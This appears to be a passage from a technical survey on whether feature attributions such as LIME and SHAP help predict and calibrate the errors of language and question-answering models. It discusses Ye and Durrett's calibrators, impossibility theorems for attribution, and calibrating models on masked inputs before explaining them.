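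Take the question "Where did Marie Curie study?" and a passage which says that Curie studied in Paris and ends with a sentence about somebody else studying in Chicago. Suppose one model answers "Paris" and another "Chicago", with these attributions for the words of the question:

| Word | Type | Model answering "Paris" | Model answering "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | question word | 0.10 | 0.14 |
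| did | verb | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Marie | proper noun | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Curie | proper noun | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| study | verb | 0.08 | 0.30 |

For proper nouns in the question, the feature is $0.12 + 0.25 = 0.37$ for the first model and $0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03$ for the second. For verbs, it is 0.09 and 0.31. The second model seems to have looked for any place where anyone studied. A forest trained on enough such examples can lower the score when the proper-noun sum is small. Three places and 25 tags give $3 + 3 \times 25 = 78$ such sums for each question. The sums lose some detail, since attributions of $+0.3$ and $-0.3$ on two names cancel, just as if neither name had mattered.

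LIME did slightly better than SHAP on all the question-answering data. Ye and Durrett suggest that SHAP gives too much weight to texts with most of their words masked, which may no longer make sense as questions. (Masking can also distort the confidence itself, as *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) found with image classifiers.)

Ye and Durrett explicitly use "calibration" to mean predicting whether an answer is right or wrong. They measure how often the forest is correct and how well its scores rank the answers, which is what matters for selective prediction, but not whether the scores are calibrated in the usual sense.

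### The same calibrator without attributions

A calibrator might do well simply because some kinds of question are harder than others. If the model tends to get questions with many names wrong, a forest could learn that from the words alone, without any information about what the model relied on. Ye and Durrett therefore trained a control without attributions. Its 85 features are 78 word-type features, the top five probabilities, and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The full calibrator adds 78 attribution sums. This control makes the study much more informative than a comparison with only the model's own confidence.

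The main measure is the area under the coverage–F1 curve. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. To draw the curve, one sorts the answers from highest to lowest score, keeps only the top fraction (the coverage) and computes the average F1 of the answers kept. The area is the mean of these averages over all levels of coverage. For example, if a model answers two of four questions perfectly and the other two completely wrong, ranking the right answers first gives average F1 scores of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 as coverage grows, with a mean of 0.79. Ranking them last gives 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.21.

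The results below, on a scale to 100, are averages over 20 random splits of the data.

| Test data | Model's own confidence | Word types without attributions | Word types with LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

Attributions add between one and two points to the control on both TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with text from the web, and HotpotQA, whose questions often require several steps of reasoning. These gains are small but steady, with standard deviations across splits of 0.2 and 0.4. On adversarial SQuAD the gain is six and a half points. The model's average F1 there is 68.0, so a random ordering of its answers would give an area of about 68, and a perfect ordering could not exceed about 94. Attributions therefore close more than a third of the gap between the control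 and the best possible result.

The attributions also help when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled examples instead of 500, the calibrator with LIME attributions still did better than the model's own confidence on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, while the control did worse.

Ye and Durrett's other experiments give weaker support. They applied a model trained on MNLI, the inference data from the CME experiments, to two tasks it had not learned: deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI) and whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC). The model was right about half the time on QNLI and 57% of the time on MRPC. The control was 74.0% accurate on QNLI and 71.8% on MRPC, and LIME attributions raised these figures to 75.0% and 73.6%. With SHAP, the gain on QNLI was only 0.2 points, less than the variation between splits. Both tasks have two possible answers, so anyone who knows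 whether the model is right also knows the correct answer. The forest was in effect a new classifier for the task, and most of its success came from the word types.

LIME needs about 2,000 extra queries per question, and the control doesn't use their results. A much simpler summary of those results, such as how often the answer changes when words are masked, might have predicted errors just as well. So the experiment shows that the masking results contain useful information, but not that word-by-word attributions are the best way to extract it.

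### Why the adversarial questions benefit most

Adversarial SQuAD appends to each passage a distractor sentence that shares many words with the question and contains a tempting wrong answer, like the sentence about Chicago. Distractors typically contain the wrong names, as Ye and Durrett point out, so a model that relies on the names in the question is more likely to have found the right sentence. Every question in this test has the same kind of distractor, and attributions to proper nouns are well suited to detecting it.

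The forest's most important features fit this explanation. On adversarial SQuAD, the top two are the attributions to proper nouns in the question and to verbs in the passage, ahead of the model's top probability. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where errors have more varied causes, the top probability ranks first. If the system answers only the quarter of adversarial questions with the highest scores, its F1 is 92.3 with attributions and 82.9 with the control. The model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD, which has no distractors, is 92.2.

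The largest gain is a problem for the view that faithfulness doesn't matter. The natural explanation is that LIME correctly identified whether the names affected the answer, which is a matter of faithfulness. Held-out performance can't confirm this explanation, but without something like it there is no obvious reason to expect the gain.

The practical case also depends on having no access to the model's weights. When Ye and Durrett used the same 500 examples to fine-tune the question-answering model, the area rose to 92.7 on adversarial SQuAD and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above their calibrator's results. The calibrator did better only on TriviaQA, by 78.7 to 77.6.

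### Moving a calibrator to other data

Ye and Durrett also trained a calibrator on one set of questions and applied it to another without new labels. This worked between TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The calibrator trained on TriviaQA reached 77.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 75.7 for the model's own confidence, and the one trained on HotpotQA reached 77.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 76.7. Attributions don't account for all of the gain, because a simpler calibrator that used only the probabilities and the two lengths reached 76.7 on HotpotQA and 77.0 on TriviaQA.

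Every calibrator transferred to or from adversarial SQuAD did worse than the model's own confidence. One trained on the adversarial questions scored 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA, about four points below the model's confidence on each. Calibrators trained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA scored 69.3 and 68.8 on the adversarial questions, where the model's confidence scored 70.9. Ye and Durrett find this unsurprising, since the adversarial questions are artificial and cause one specific kind of error. But attributions helped most on these questions, and what the calibrator learned from them made it worse than the original confidence on the other datasets. If predictive success is the only justification for a calibrator, its use is justified only on data like those on which someone has tested it.

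In a further experiment, Ye and Durrett trained calibrators on a mixture of ordinary SQuAD and one other source, then tested them on ordinary SQuAD mixed with a source they had not seen. After training on SQuAD and TriviaQA, the calibrator scored 90.9 on SQuAD mixed with its adversarial version, while the control scored 85.3. Some of what the calibrator learned did carry over to adversarial questions here, but this test is easier because half of the questions come from a familiar source, and a calibrator raises its score a good deal just by ranking ordinary questions above adversarial ones.

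### Other attribution methods in the same calibrator

If faithfulness made attributions useful, more faithful methods should produce better calibrators. In *CATfOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) fed five kinds of attribution to a calibrator of Ye and Durrett's design and scored each for comprehensiveness, a common test of faithfulness. The paper is mainly about adding machine-written questions to training data, but the results below are for an ordinary RoBERTa. The first three columns give the area under the curve, and comprehensiveness is averaged over six test sets.

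| Features of the calibrator | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 68.5 | 58.3 | 74.0 | – |
| With SHAP | 84.3 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 0.35 |
| With integrated gradients | 77.9 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 0.38 |
| With gradient times input | 78.1 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 0.36 |
| With scaled attention | 78.1 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 0.34 |
| With attention weights | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.9 | 0.33 |

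SHAP is six points ahead on the adversarial questions, but integrated gradients has the highest comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is nearly the same for every method, at 0.51 or 0.52. These results support the idea that a more useful explanation need not be more faithful, though the spread in comprehensiveness is narrow and the averages may hide differences on the adversarial set.

Sachdeva and colleagues did not run the control with word types alone. The other four methods scored about 78 on adversarial SQuAD, and Ye and Durrett's control scored 77.4 there without any attributions. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models separately, but these four methods may have added very little to the word types.

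Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that calibrators work better with concise explanations, because the models with higher sufficiency were generally easier to calibrate. But when they trained RoBERTa on questions written by Flan-UL2, a large language model, the sufficiency of its SHAP attributions fell from 0.51 to 0.48, while the calibrator's results improved on all three test sets in the table.

They also report a measure that Ye and Durrett's evaluation lacks, the macro-average calibration error:

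$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\text{average of } (1-\hat{p}) \text{ over right answers} \;+\; \text{average of } \hat{p} \text{ over wrong answers}\Bigr]$$

Lower error is better, and any system that gives every answer the same confidence scores exactly 0.5. Adding SHAP attributions changed the error from 0.474 to 0.471 on adversarial SQuAD, from 0.539 to 0.545 on TriviaQA and from 0.502 to 0.504 on HotpotQA. The large improvement in ranking on the first two sets came with almost no improvement in the confidence values, at least by this measure.

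### Free-text explanations that are wrong in useful ways

Explanations written in sentences provide a cleaner example of unreliable explanations that predict errors. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave language models of the GPT-3 generation a few worked examples and had them write an explanation with each answer. They judged whether each explanation was factual, meaning that it agreed with the passage, and consistent, meaning that the model's answer followed from it. In one case, InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, wrote that a manga series had 64 chapters. According to the passage, that series had 24 chapters and a different one had 64.

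Some of the tests used simple artificial puzzles, such as working out who "hangs out with a student" from a list of eight facts. InstructGPT answered first and then explained its answer. Its explanations were consistent with its answers 95% of the time but factual only 52% of the time. Factuality still predicted correctness well. In 90% of cases, either the explanation was factual and the answer was right, or the explanation was not factual and the answer was wrong. When Ye and Durrett went through the model's top five answers and took the first one with a factual explanation, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

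The explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce it, but it still predicted errors. Factuality differs from faithfulness, though, because it measures whether the explanation matches the passage, not whether it describes how the model reached its answer. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can be informative for reasons other than describing the model.

Outside the artificial puzzles, no simple rule can check factuality, so they approximated it by word overlap. For each sentence $E$ of the explanation, they took the share of its words that also occur in the best-matching paragraph $P$, and then used the lowest share:

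$$v = \min_{E}\,\max_{P}\,\frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}$$

A small calibrator, $\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$, then adjusts the model's probabilities $p$ using this one extra number, $v$. On an inference task, the calibrator can change the answer as well as the confidence. After training on 128 labelled examples, its accuracy was 68.5% with the overlap score and 65.4% with probabilities alone. With only 32 examples, adding the score gave no gain. On an adversarial version of HotpotQA, the area under a similar curve, with accuracy in place of F1, rose from 64.4 to 68.8.

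### Error predictors since 2025

In some later work, the attributions come from the model's own report. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, compared a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, on predicting kidney injury from 300 hospital records. They prompted Qwen for a prediction, a confidence and the five features that mattered most, and took XGBoost's top five from SHAP. They measured the disagreement between the two lists as $1 - \tau$, where $\tau$ is a rank correlation between $-1$ and 1. A calibrator used this and other measures of agreement, along with both models' confidences, to predict whether Qwen was right, and ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.080.

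That fall is weak evidence that the attributions helped. Qwen gave nearly every patient a confidence of about 0.94 and was right 68.3% of the time, so replacing every confidence with 0.683 would bring ECE close to zero without any attributions. The calibrator's AUROC of 0.71 is better evidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. But XGBoost's confidence was also an input, and Qwen's accuracy varied with it, from 54% where XGBoost's confidence was lowest to 74% in the middle range. Dasula and colleagues report no calibrator without the attribution features, so how much these features contributed is unknown.

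Qwen's lists also seem to describe its behaviour poorly. When the prompt included XGBoost's top features but no worked examples, the overlap between the two models' lists rose from 0.15 to 0.66, but Qwen's accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. Qwen had largely copied the features into its explanation while making much the same predictions.

Other researchers use the model's internal workings instead of the input words, mostly to detect hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained a classifier on patterns in attention weights, and *H-Neurons* (2025) describes a linear classifier that uses the contributions of individual neurons. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) uses the tendency of hallucinated words to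 depend mainly on the words just before them, as linking words normally do, and less on the source text further back.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, went furthest in this direction. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with more interpretable substitutes and, for each step of its written reasoning, drew a graph of how much each internal feature contributed to later ones and to the output. A classifier then used properties of the graph to predict whether the step was wrong. On artificial arithmetic problems, its AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best of ten other methods. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.702, compared with 0.626. The graph properties also include the model's final probability and the strength of its internal activations, so here too it is unclear how much of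 the performance comes from the attributions.

The classifiers again transferred poorly to new tasks. The one trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best method that needed no training. A classifier trained on labelled data from all the tasks did about as well on each as the specialised ones, except on a set of logic problems.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a feature that predicts an error could be a cause of it. Given $7 \times ((5 + 9) + 7)$, the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. Their classifier flagged the step, and they traced the flag to a single internal feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 next and reached the right answer, 147. They present this and one similar repair as a proof of concept.

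A larger test of the same idea had weaker results. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) used attributions to select 100 internal features of two small Gemma 3 models on multiple-choice questions, and trained a classifier on them to predict wrong answers. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers trained on 100 randomly chosen features. Changing the selected features one at a time shifted the model's preference between answers far more than changing random ones, but it did not correct detectably more mistakes. Of the 711 features that the classifiers relied on, 95.5% failed a screen for dependence on superficial properties, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the letter of the correct one. A predictor built on such features can do well on held-out questions in the same format but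 may stop working when someone rearranges the options.

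## The view that explanations are too unreliable to act on

Acting on an attribution requires inferring from it how the classifier behaves, and sceptics worry that the scores may not support that inference. This concern is more basic than whether error predictors transfer to new data.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this kind for SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that shares two of their properties. Lowering a classifier's confidence because it seems to have relied on the wrong word requires the sort of inference that the theorem limits. The researchers don't discuss confidence themselves, and they don't think that explaining models is hopeless.

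### One feature, two slopes

Take a classifier whose input is a single number $x$, such as one coordinate of a word's embedding. At the reference input, $x = 0$, its output is 0.5. At the real input, $x = 1$, its output is 0.9. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution:

$$a = F(1) - F(0) = 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$$

Many functions pass through these two points. Here are two of them:

$$F_A(x) = 0.5 + 0.4x, \qquad F_B(x) = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.6x & \text{if } x \le 0.8 \\ 0.98 - 0.4(x - 0.8) & \text{if } x > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

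Every complete method gives both functions an attribution of 0.4. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient of $F_B$ along the path from the baseline to $x = 1$, which gives $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. Yet if $x$ rises to 1.1, the first function's output rises to 0.94 and the second's falls to 0.86. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that more of the feature would raise the output. The gradient at $x = 1$ does distinguish the functions, since it is $+0.4$ for the first and $-0.4$ for the second.

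Functions that behave identically around the real input can also receive different attributions. A third function could match $F_A$ exactly from 0.8 upwards but start from 0.1 at the reference input. Its attribution would be 0.8, twice that of $F_A$.

Zero attributions are no safer to rely on, since a function can return to its starting value and still be steep there. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials on this ground, for inferring from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' measure of survival.

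### The theorem and its assumptions

The general result concerns models with many features. Fix an input, one of its features, a distance $\delta$ and a reference (a single input or a distribution of inputs). Then choose any two ways the output might depend on that feature within $\delta$ of its actual value, such as rising and falling. A user sees the attributions and has to decide which of the two the model follows, using any rule, including a random one. Let $h(a)$ be the probability that the user answers "falling" after seeing attributions $a$.

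Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its worst case. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains all the models that rise and $\mathcal{F}_1$ all those that fall, the guaranteed success rates are

$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(a(F))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(a(F)),$$

where "inf" is, in effect, the lowest value over the set. For every method that is complete and linear,

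$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1.$$

A user who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so no rule guarantees anything better than guessing.

Linearity extends the one-feature example to larger models. When a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, linearity requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. This lets Bilodeau and colleagues build a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution. They take a rising model and a falling one with equal attributions. The user's rule gives both the same $h$, so its chances of being right, $1 - h$ on one model and $h$ on the other, add up to 1.

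The proof assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its actual one, and that the reference puts some weight on values more than $\delta$ away, as an all-zero baseline usually does. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include functions that have the chosen behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this assumption.

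The theorem fails for linear models, which don't meet its condition. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that if a model is smooth enough, any complete and linear method that also satisfies the sensitivity axiom equals gradient times input plus a remainder. When the model is linear, the remainder is zero and one can read the slope directly from the attribution. The difficulty comes from bends in the model's function between the reference and the input.

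### The same problem with words

Text fits the first assumption awkwardly. Embeddings are continuous, but a point a tenth of the way from "good" to "bad" doesn't correspond to a word. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values, though they don't write out the extension. When SHAP treats a word as either visible or masked, the word has only two possible values. For a one-word text, the problem then disappears, because the attribution is exactly the change in output from masking the word.

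Under the probabilities assumed earlier, the review "not good" had SHAP scores of $-0.45$ for "not" and $+0.05$ for "good". A second classifier also produces these scores, even though its probabilities are quite different.

| Visible words | Probability of "positive", first classifier | Probability of "positive", second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
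| "not good" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the second classifier, adding "good" raises the probability by 0.05 whether or not "not" is visible, so the score for "good" is $+0.05$. Both classifiers have the same scores and the same output on the full review. But masking "good" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.10 to 0.40 in the first and lowers it from 0.10 to 0.05 in the second. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether "good" was pushing this review towards "positive" or away from it.

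SHAP also has two versions, and the theorem covers the more common one, which fills in absent features without regard to the visible ones. The other fills them in with values that are likely given the visible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it but haven't proved one. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two versions agree in general only when features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

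### Average cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem can hold even if ordinary training never produces the misleading models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a calculation and a set of experiments.

The calculation uses simple functions such as $F(x) = cx^2 - x$, with $c$ drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. In one example, $c = 1$, the reference inputs average 0, and their squares average 0.6. At $x = 1$ the output is 0 and the average reference output is 0.6, so the attribution is $-0.6$, even though the slope there is $+1$. Under the conditions that Bilodeau and colleagues set on the reference, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of such functions, but always for fewer than half. The sign is therefore poor evidence about one model, though it does carry some information.

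They trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, ten networks for each dataset. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed much. They tried to predict both from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method clearly beat chance.

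These results weaken the reply that real networks are well behaved. However, they concern small changes to a feature, while SHAP compares the input with a reference that may be far from it. None of the experiments used text, and a system that adjusts confidence on text is more likely to depend on the effect of removing a whole word, which is closer to what SHAP measures.

### Asking the model directly

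Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a range $\delta$ of one feature, and the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit. With $n$ random queries in that range, a simple test never raises a false alarm and finds a real dependence with probability

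$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the dependence, and five queries detect it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features may matter together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate over 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

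To apply this advice to confidence, one changes the words and watches the probability. If a classifier labels "a fast funny highly enjoyable movie" positive with confidence 0.95, one could delete "enjoyable", swap it for "tolerable", or change "movie" to "film". If the last change cut the probability to 0.6, the original 0.95 would look doubtful, since the two words mean the same thing here. In question answering, a check can take just one query, compared with about 2,000 for LIME. Ye and Durrett's calibrator relied heavily on LIME's scores for names in the question. To find out whether "Marie Curie" affected the answer "Chicago", one can put in another name and see whether the answer changes.

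LIME and SHAP also query the model, but they compress the results into one number per word. This can lose information, as the two classifiers in the table show. A direct query preserves the result of a specific test, but a person has to choose the test. A classifier may also respond oddly to a sentence with words removed, a usual problem with altered text.

A direct answer about whether a prediction changes with the wording is also not a confidence score, because a prediction can stay the same under every change and still be wrong. Researchers would need labelled examples to learn how often the predictions that do change are wrong, just as Ye and Durrett needed them for attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues do not test direct answers as a guide to confidence.

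### Correlated features and retrained models

A second impossibility result concerns what happens when one trains the same kind of model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model's attribution for one feature is higher than for another, the ranking puts that feature first.
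- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model trained on the data.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP.)

They assume that, for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class gives the first a higher attribution and some other model gives the second a higher one. The proof is then short, and a computer has checked it. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Stability requires the same order for both models, and for one of them that order is unfaithful. (Caraker and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.)

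The assumption tends to hold when training involves some randomness and the correlated features are about equally useful. In a breast-cancer dataset, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time across 50 retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but unequal importance, swapped 2% of the time. Using a 10% threshold for instability, 52 of 77 public datasets had at least one correlated pair with an unstable order.

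The evidence on text is thinner. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 2,000 sentences labelled for sentiment, using five random seeds, and ranked words by the attention they received. The order of neighbouring words was unstable for 14.5% of pairs, including "not" and "bad", but whole-sentence rankings had an average correlation of 0.956. They call this result suggestive and don't claim that the theorem covers it. The top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of documents when they used tree-based models trained on word frequencies in newsgroup messages.

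How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who wants to know which words in a review are evidence of its sentiment should worry if the answer changes with the random seed. Adjusting one classifier's confidence doesn't require stability, because two classifiers that rely on different words should get different scores. The theorem's definition of "faithful" also takes each model's attributions as given, so the theorem doesn't cast doubt on whether they describe the model. Caraker and colleagues' remedy, which averages SHAP scores over 25 or more models, would remove information about the one in use. Since retraining can change the ranking, a calibrator may need refitting each time someone retrains the classifier.

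### Same predictions, different explanations

The sceptics' most visible evidence is that explanations disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) uses only SHAP and varies the model instead.

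The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, with average accuracies between 79% and 83%. It compared their SHAP rankings only on inputs that all five models labelled the same. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both XGBoost and logistic regression rated as likely to reoffend, SHAP ranked prior convictions first for one model and age first for the other.

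Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem that the gap between tree-based and linear models persists however much data they get. It assumes that the true relationship contains at least one interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Unlike linear models, trees can represent interactions. In a controlled test on identical training data, the correlation was 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression, and exactly 1 between XGBoost models with different seeds. The perfect correlation may mean little, because Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost without random subsampling produces the same rankings whatever the seed.

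Words often interact, as in "not good". But people who build text classifiers today mostly choose between transformers, and the theorem predicts no lasting gap between models that can represent the same functions. The more relevant figure is for small neural networks of the same kind, which disagreed substantially in 34.4% of comparisons. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the randomness of training and leaves the question open for transformers.

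Two models that agree on a label may reach it differently, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ too. Their confidence may also differ, since the study matched labels and not probabilities. If both models output 0.5 on the reference input, the SHAP values must sum to 0.05 for a model that outputs 0.55 and to 0.49 for one that outputs 0.99. So the finding is a good reason not to treat one model's attributions as facts about the case itself, such as why a defendant is dangerous, but a much weaker reason to doubt them as descriptions of that model.

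### What a calibrator needs

The first theorem concerns what attributions for a fixed input can reveal about an unknown model. A calibrator instead works with a fixed model and varying inputs, and it can learn from labelled examples. It needs attributions that correlate with errors often enough for that model on the data it will be used on, even if the same relationship doesn't hold for every possible network.

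Even a crude cue can be useful by that standard. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and the names in the question have low attributions in 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. When the names score low, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.54,$$

and when they don't, it is about 0.80. The cue misses four errors in ten, but a calibrator that uses it reports better confidence than a flat 0.70. Its average success rates, 0.6 on wrong answers and 0.7 on right ones, add up to 1.3. The theorem doesn't forbid this, because its limit of 1 applies to guarantees over all models.

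Ye and Durrett's held-out results are therefore compatible with what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. But the theorem does undermine using those results to infer how the model reasons. If low scores for names predict errors, the reason may be that the model ignored the names, but SHAP or integrated-gradients scores can't establish that without further assumptions or direct queries. (The proof doesn't cover LIME, which is neither complete nor linear in the theorem's sense.) Without knowing how the model reasons, we have less reason to expect the pattern to hold on new data.

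Unfaithful explanations would be a bigger problem for Li and colleagues, because their rule treats attributions as facts about the model's behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover their method either, since scaled attention isn't complete, but that doesn't show that the method is faithful. Scaled attention uses the gradient at the current attention weight, which describes the effect of a very small change in that weight. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.4 and the gradient is 0.5, for a score of 0.2. With that same score, reducing the weight to zero lowers the output by 0.2 if the output is a straight line in the weight, but hardly changes it if the curve flattens just below 0.4.

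Even a correct account of how an attention weight affects the prediction would only partly show how the word affects it. CME takes its weights from the second-to-last layer, and by then earlier layers have already mixed the words' representations. The position of "good" may carry information from "not", so setting its attention weight to zero there differs from deleting "good" from the review.

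## The view that a model must be calibrated before it is explained

Thomas Decker, Volker Tresp and Florian Buettner think researchers can fix part of the unreliability that sceptics treat as a reason not to act on attributions. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, they point out that LIME and SHAP build their scores from a model's outputs on masked inputs. These inputs look unlike anything in the training data, and the model's probabilities for them are often badly calibrated. They advise calibrating the model on masked inputs before explaining it.

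*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan on which a classifier correctly detects a tumour. Blacking out parts of the image that don't contain the tumour flips the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A method that scores regions by masking them would count those irrelevant parts as evidence of a tumour.

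### How miscalibration hides what a feature is worth

Decker and colleagues begin with explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Let $f_S(X)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are visible, and $f_\emptyset(X)$ its output when all of them are masked. The predictive power of $S$ is the amount by which seeing these features reduces the model's average loss:

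$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f_\emptyset(X)_Y\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f_S(X)_Y\bigr]$$

The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class $Y$. They prove that

$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset(X)\bigr) + I\bigl(f_S(X), Y\bigr) - \text{CE}_{\text{KL}}(f_S),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ again measures how far one distribution is from another. In words:

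- The baseline bias, $D_{\text{KL}}(P_Y \| f_\emptyset(X))$, is the gap between the real class frequencies and the model's output when it sees nothing. A model with no evidence should simply report the class frequencies.
- The information, $I(f_S(X), Y)$, is how much the model's output on the visible features reduces uncertainty about the true label.
- The calibration error, $\text{CE}_{\text{KL}}(f_S)$, is the average gap between the probabilities the model reports when it sees only $S$ and how often each class is then correct. It plays the same role as ECE but measures the gap with $D_{\text{KL}}$.

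The proof uses the known fact that the average cross-entropy loss equals the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the prediction, plus the calibration error. When everything is masked, the prediction carries no information, so the loss is the full uncertainty about the label plus the baseline bias. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the formula.

Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive. With every word masked, a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.2, so the baseline bias is 0.223. With only the adjectives visible, it predicts each class half the time, always with confidence 0.99, and is right 80% of the time. The adjectives then provide 0.193 units of information, but the calibration error is 0.429. Their predictive power is

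$$0.223 + 0.193 - 0.429 = -0.013.$$

The adjectives seem slightly worse than useless, even though they let the classifier label four in five reviews correctly. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated on every masked version, the baseline bias and the calibration error would be zero, and the predictive power would equal the information, 0.193. Calibration error can change which set of features looks better, because it may be large for one set and small for another, whereas the baseline bias is the same for every set.

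### The bound on a single explanation

Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so the decomposition doesn't directly cover the explanation of one review. For that case, Decker and colleagues offer a bound. Let $\phi(x)$ be the attributions of the $d$ features of input $x$, and $\phi^*(x)$ the attributions that the model would have if it were perfectly calibrated under every mask. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

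$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \phi(x) - \phi^*(x) \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; 2\,\text{CE}_{\text{KL}}^{\max} + \sqrt{8 \log(1/\delta)},$$

where $\text{CE}_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all possible sets of visible features. They conclude that calibrating on complete inputs alone isn't enough, because the error under masking is what enters the bound.

The bound hardly constrains any real explanation, though. For 95% certainty, $\delta = 0.05$ and the second term is $\sqrt{8 \log 20} \approx 4.9$. A SHAP score for a probability is an average of changes in that probability, so it lies between $-1$ and 1. Two such scores differ by at most 2, so their squared difference is at most 4, and the inequality allows every possible distortion, even for a perfectly calibrated model. It can exclude a distortion only when the required certainty is below about 86%. This follows from the inequality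 as stated, regardless of its proof, and *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, the earlier version of the work, states the same inequality.

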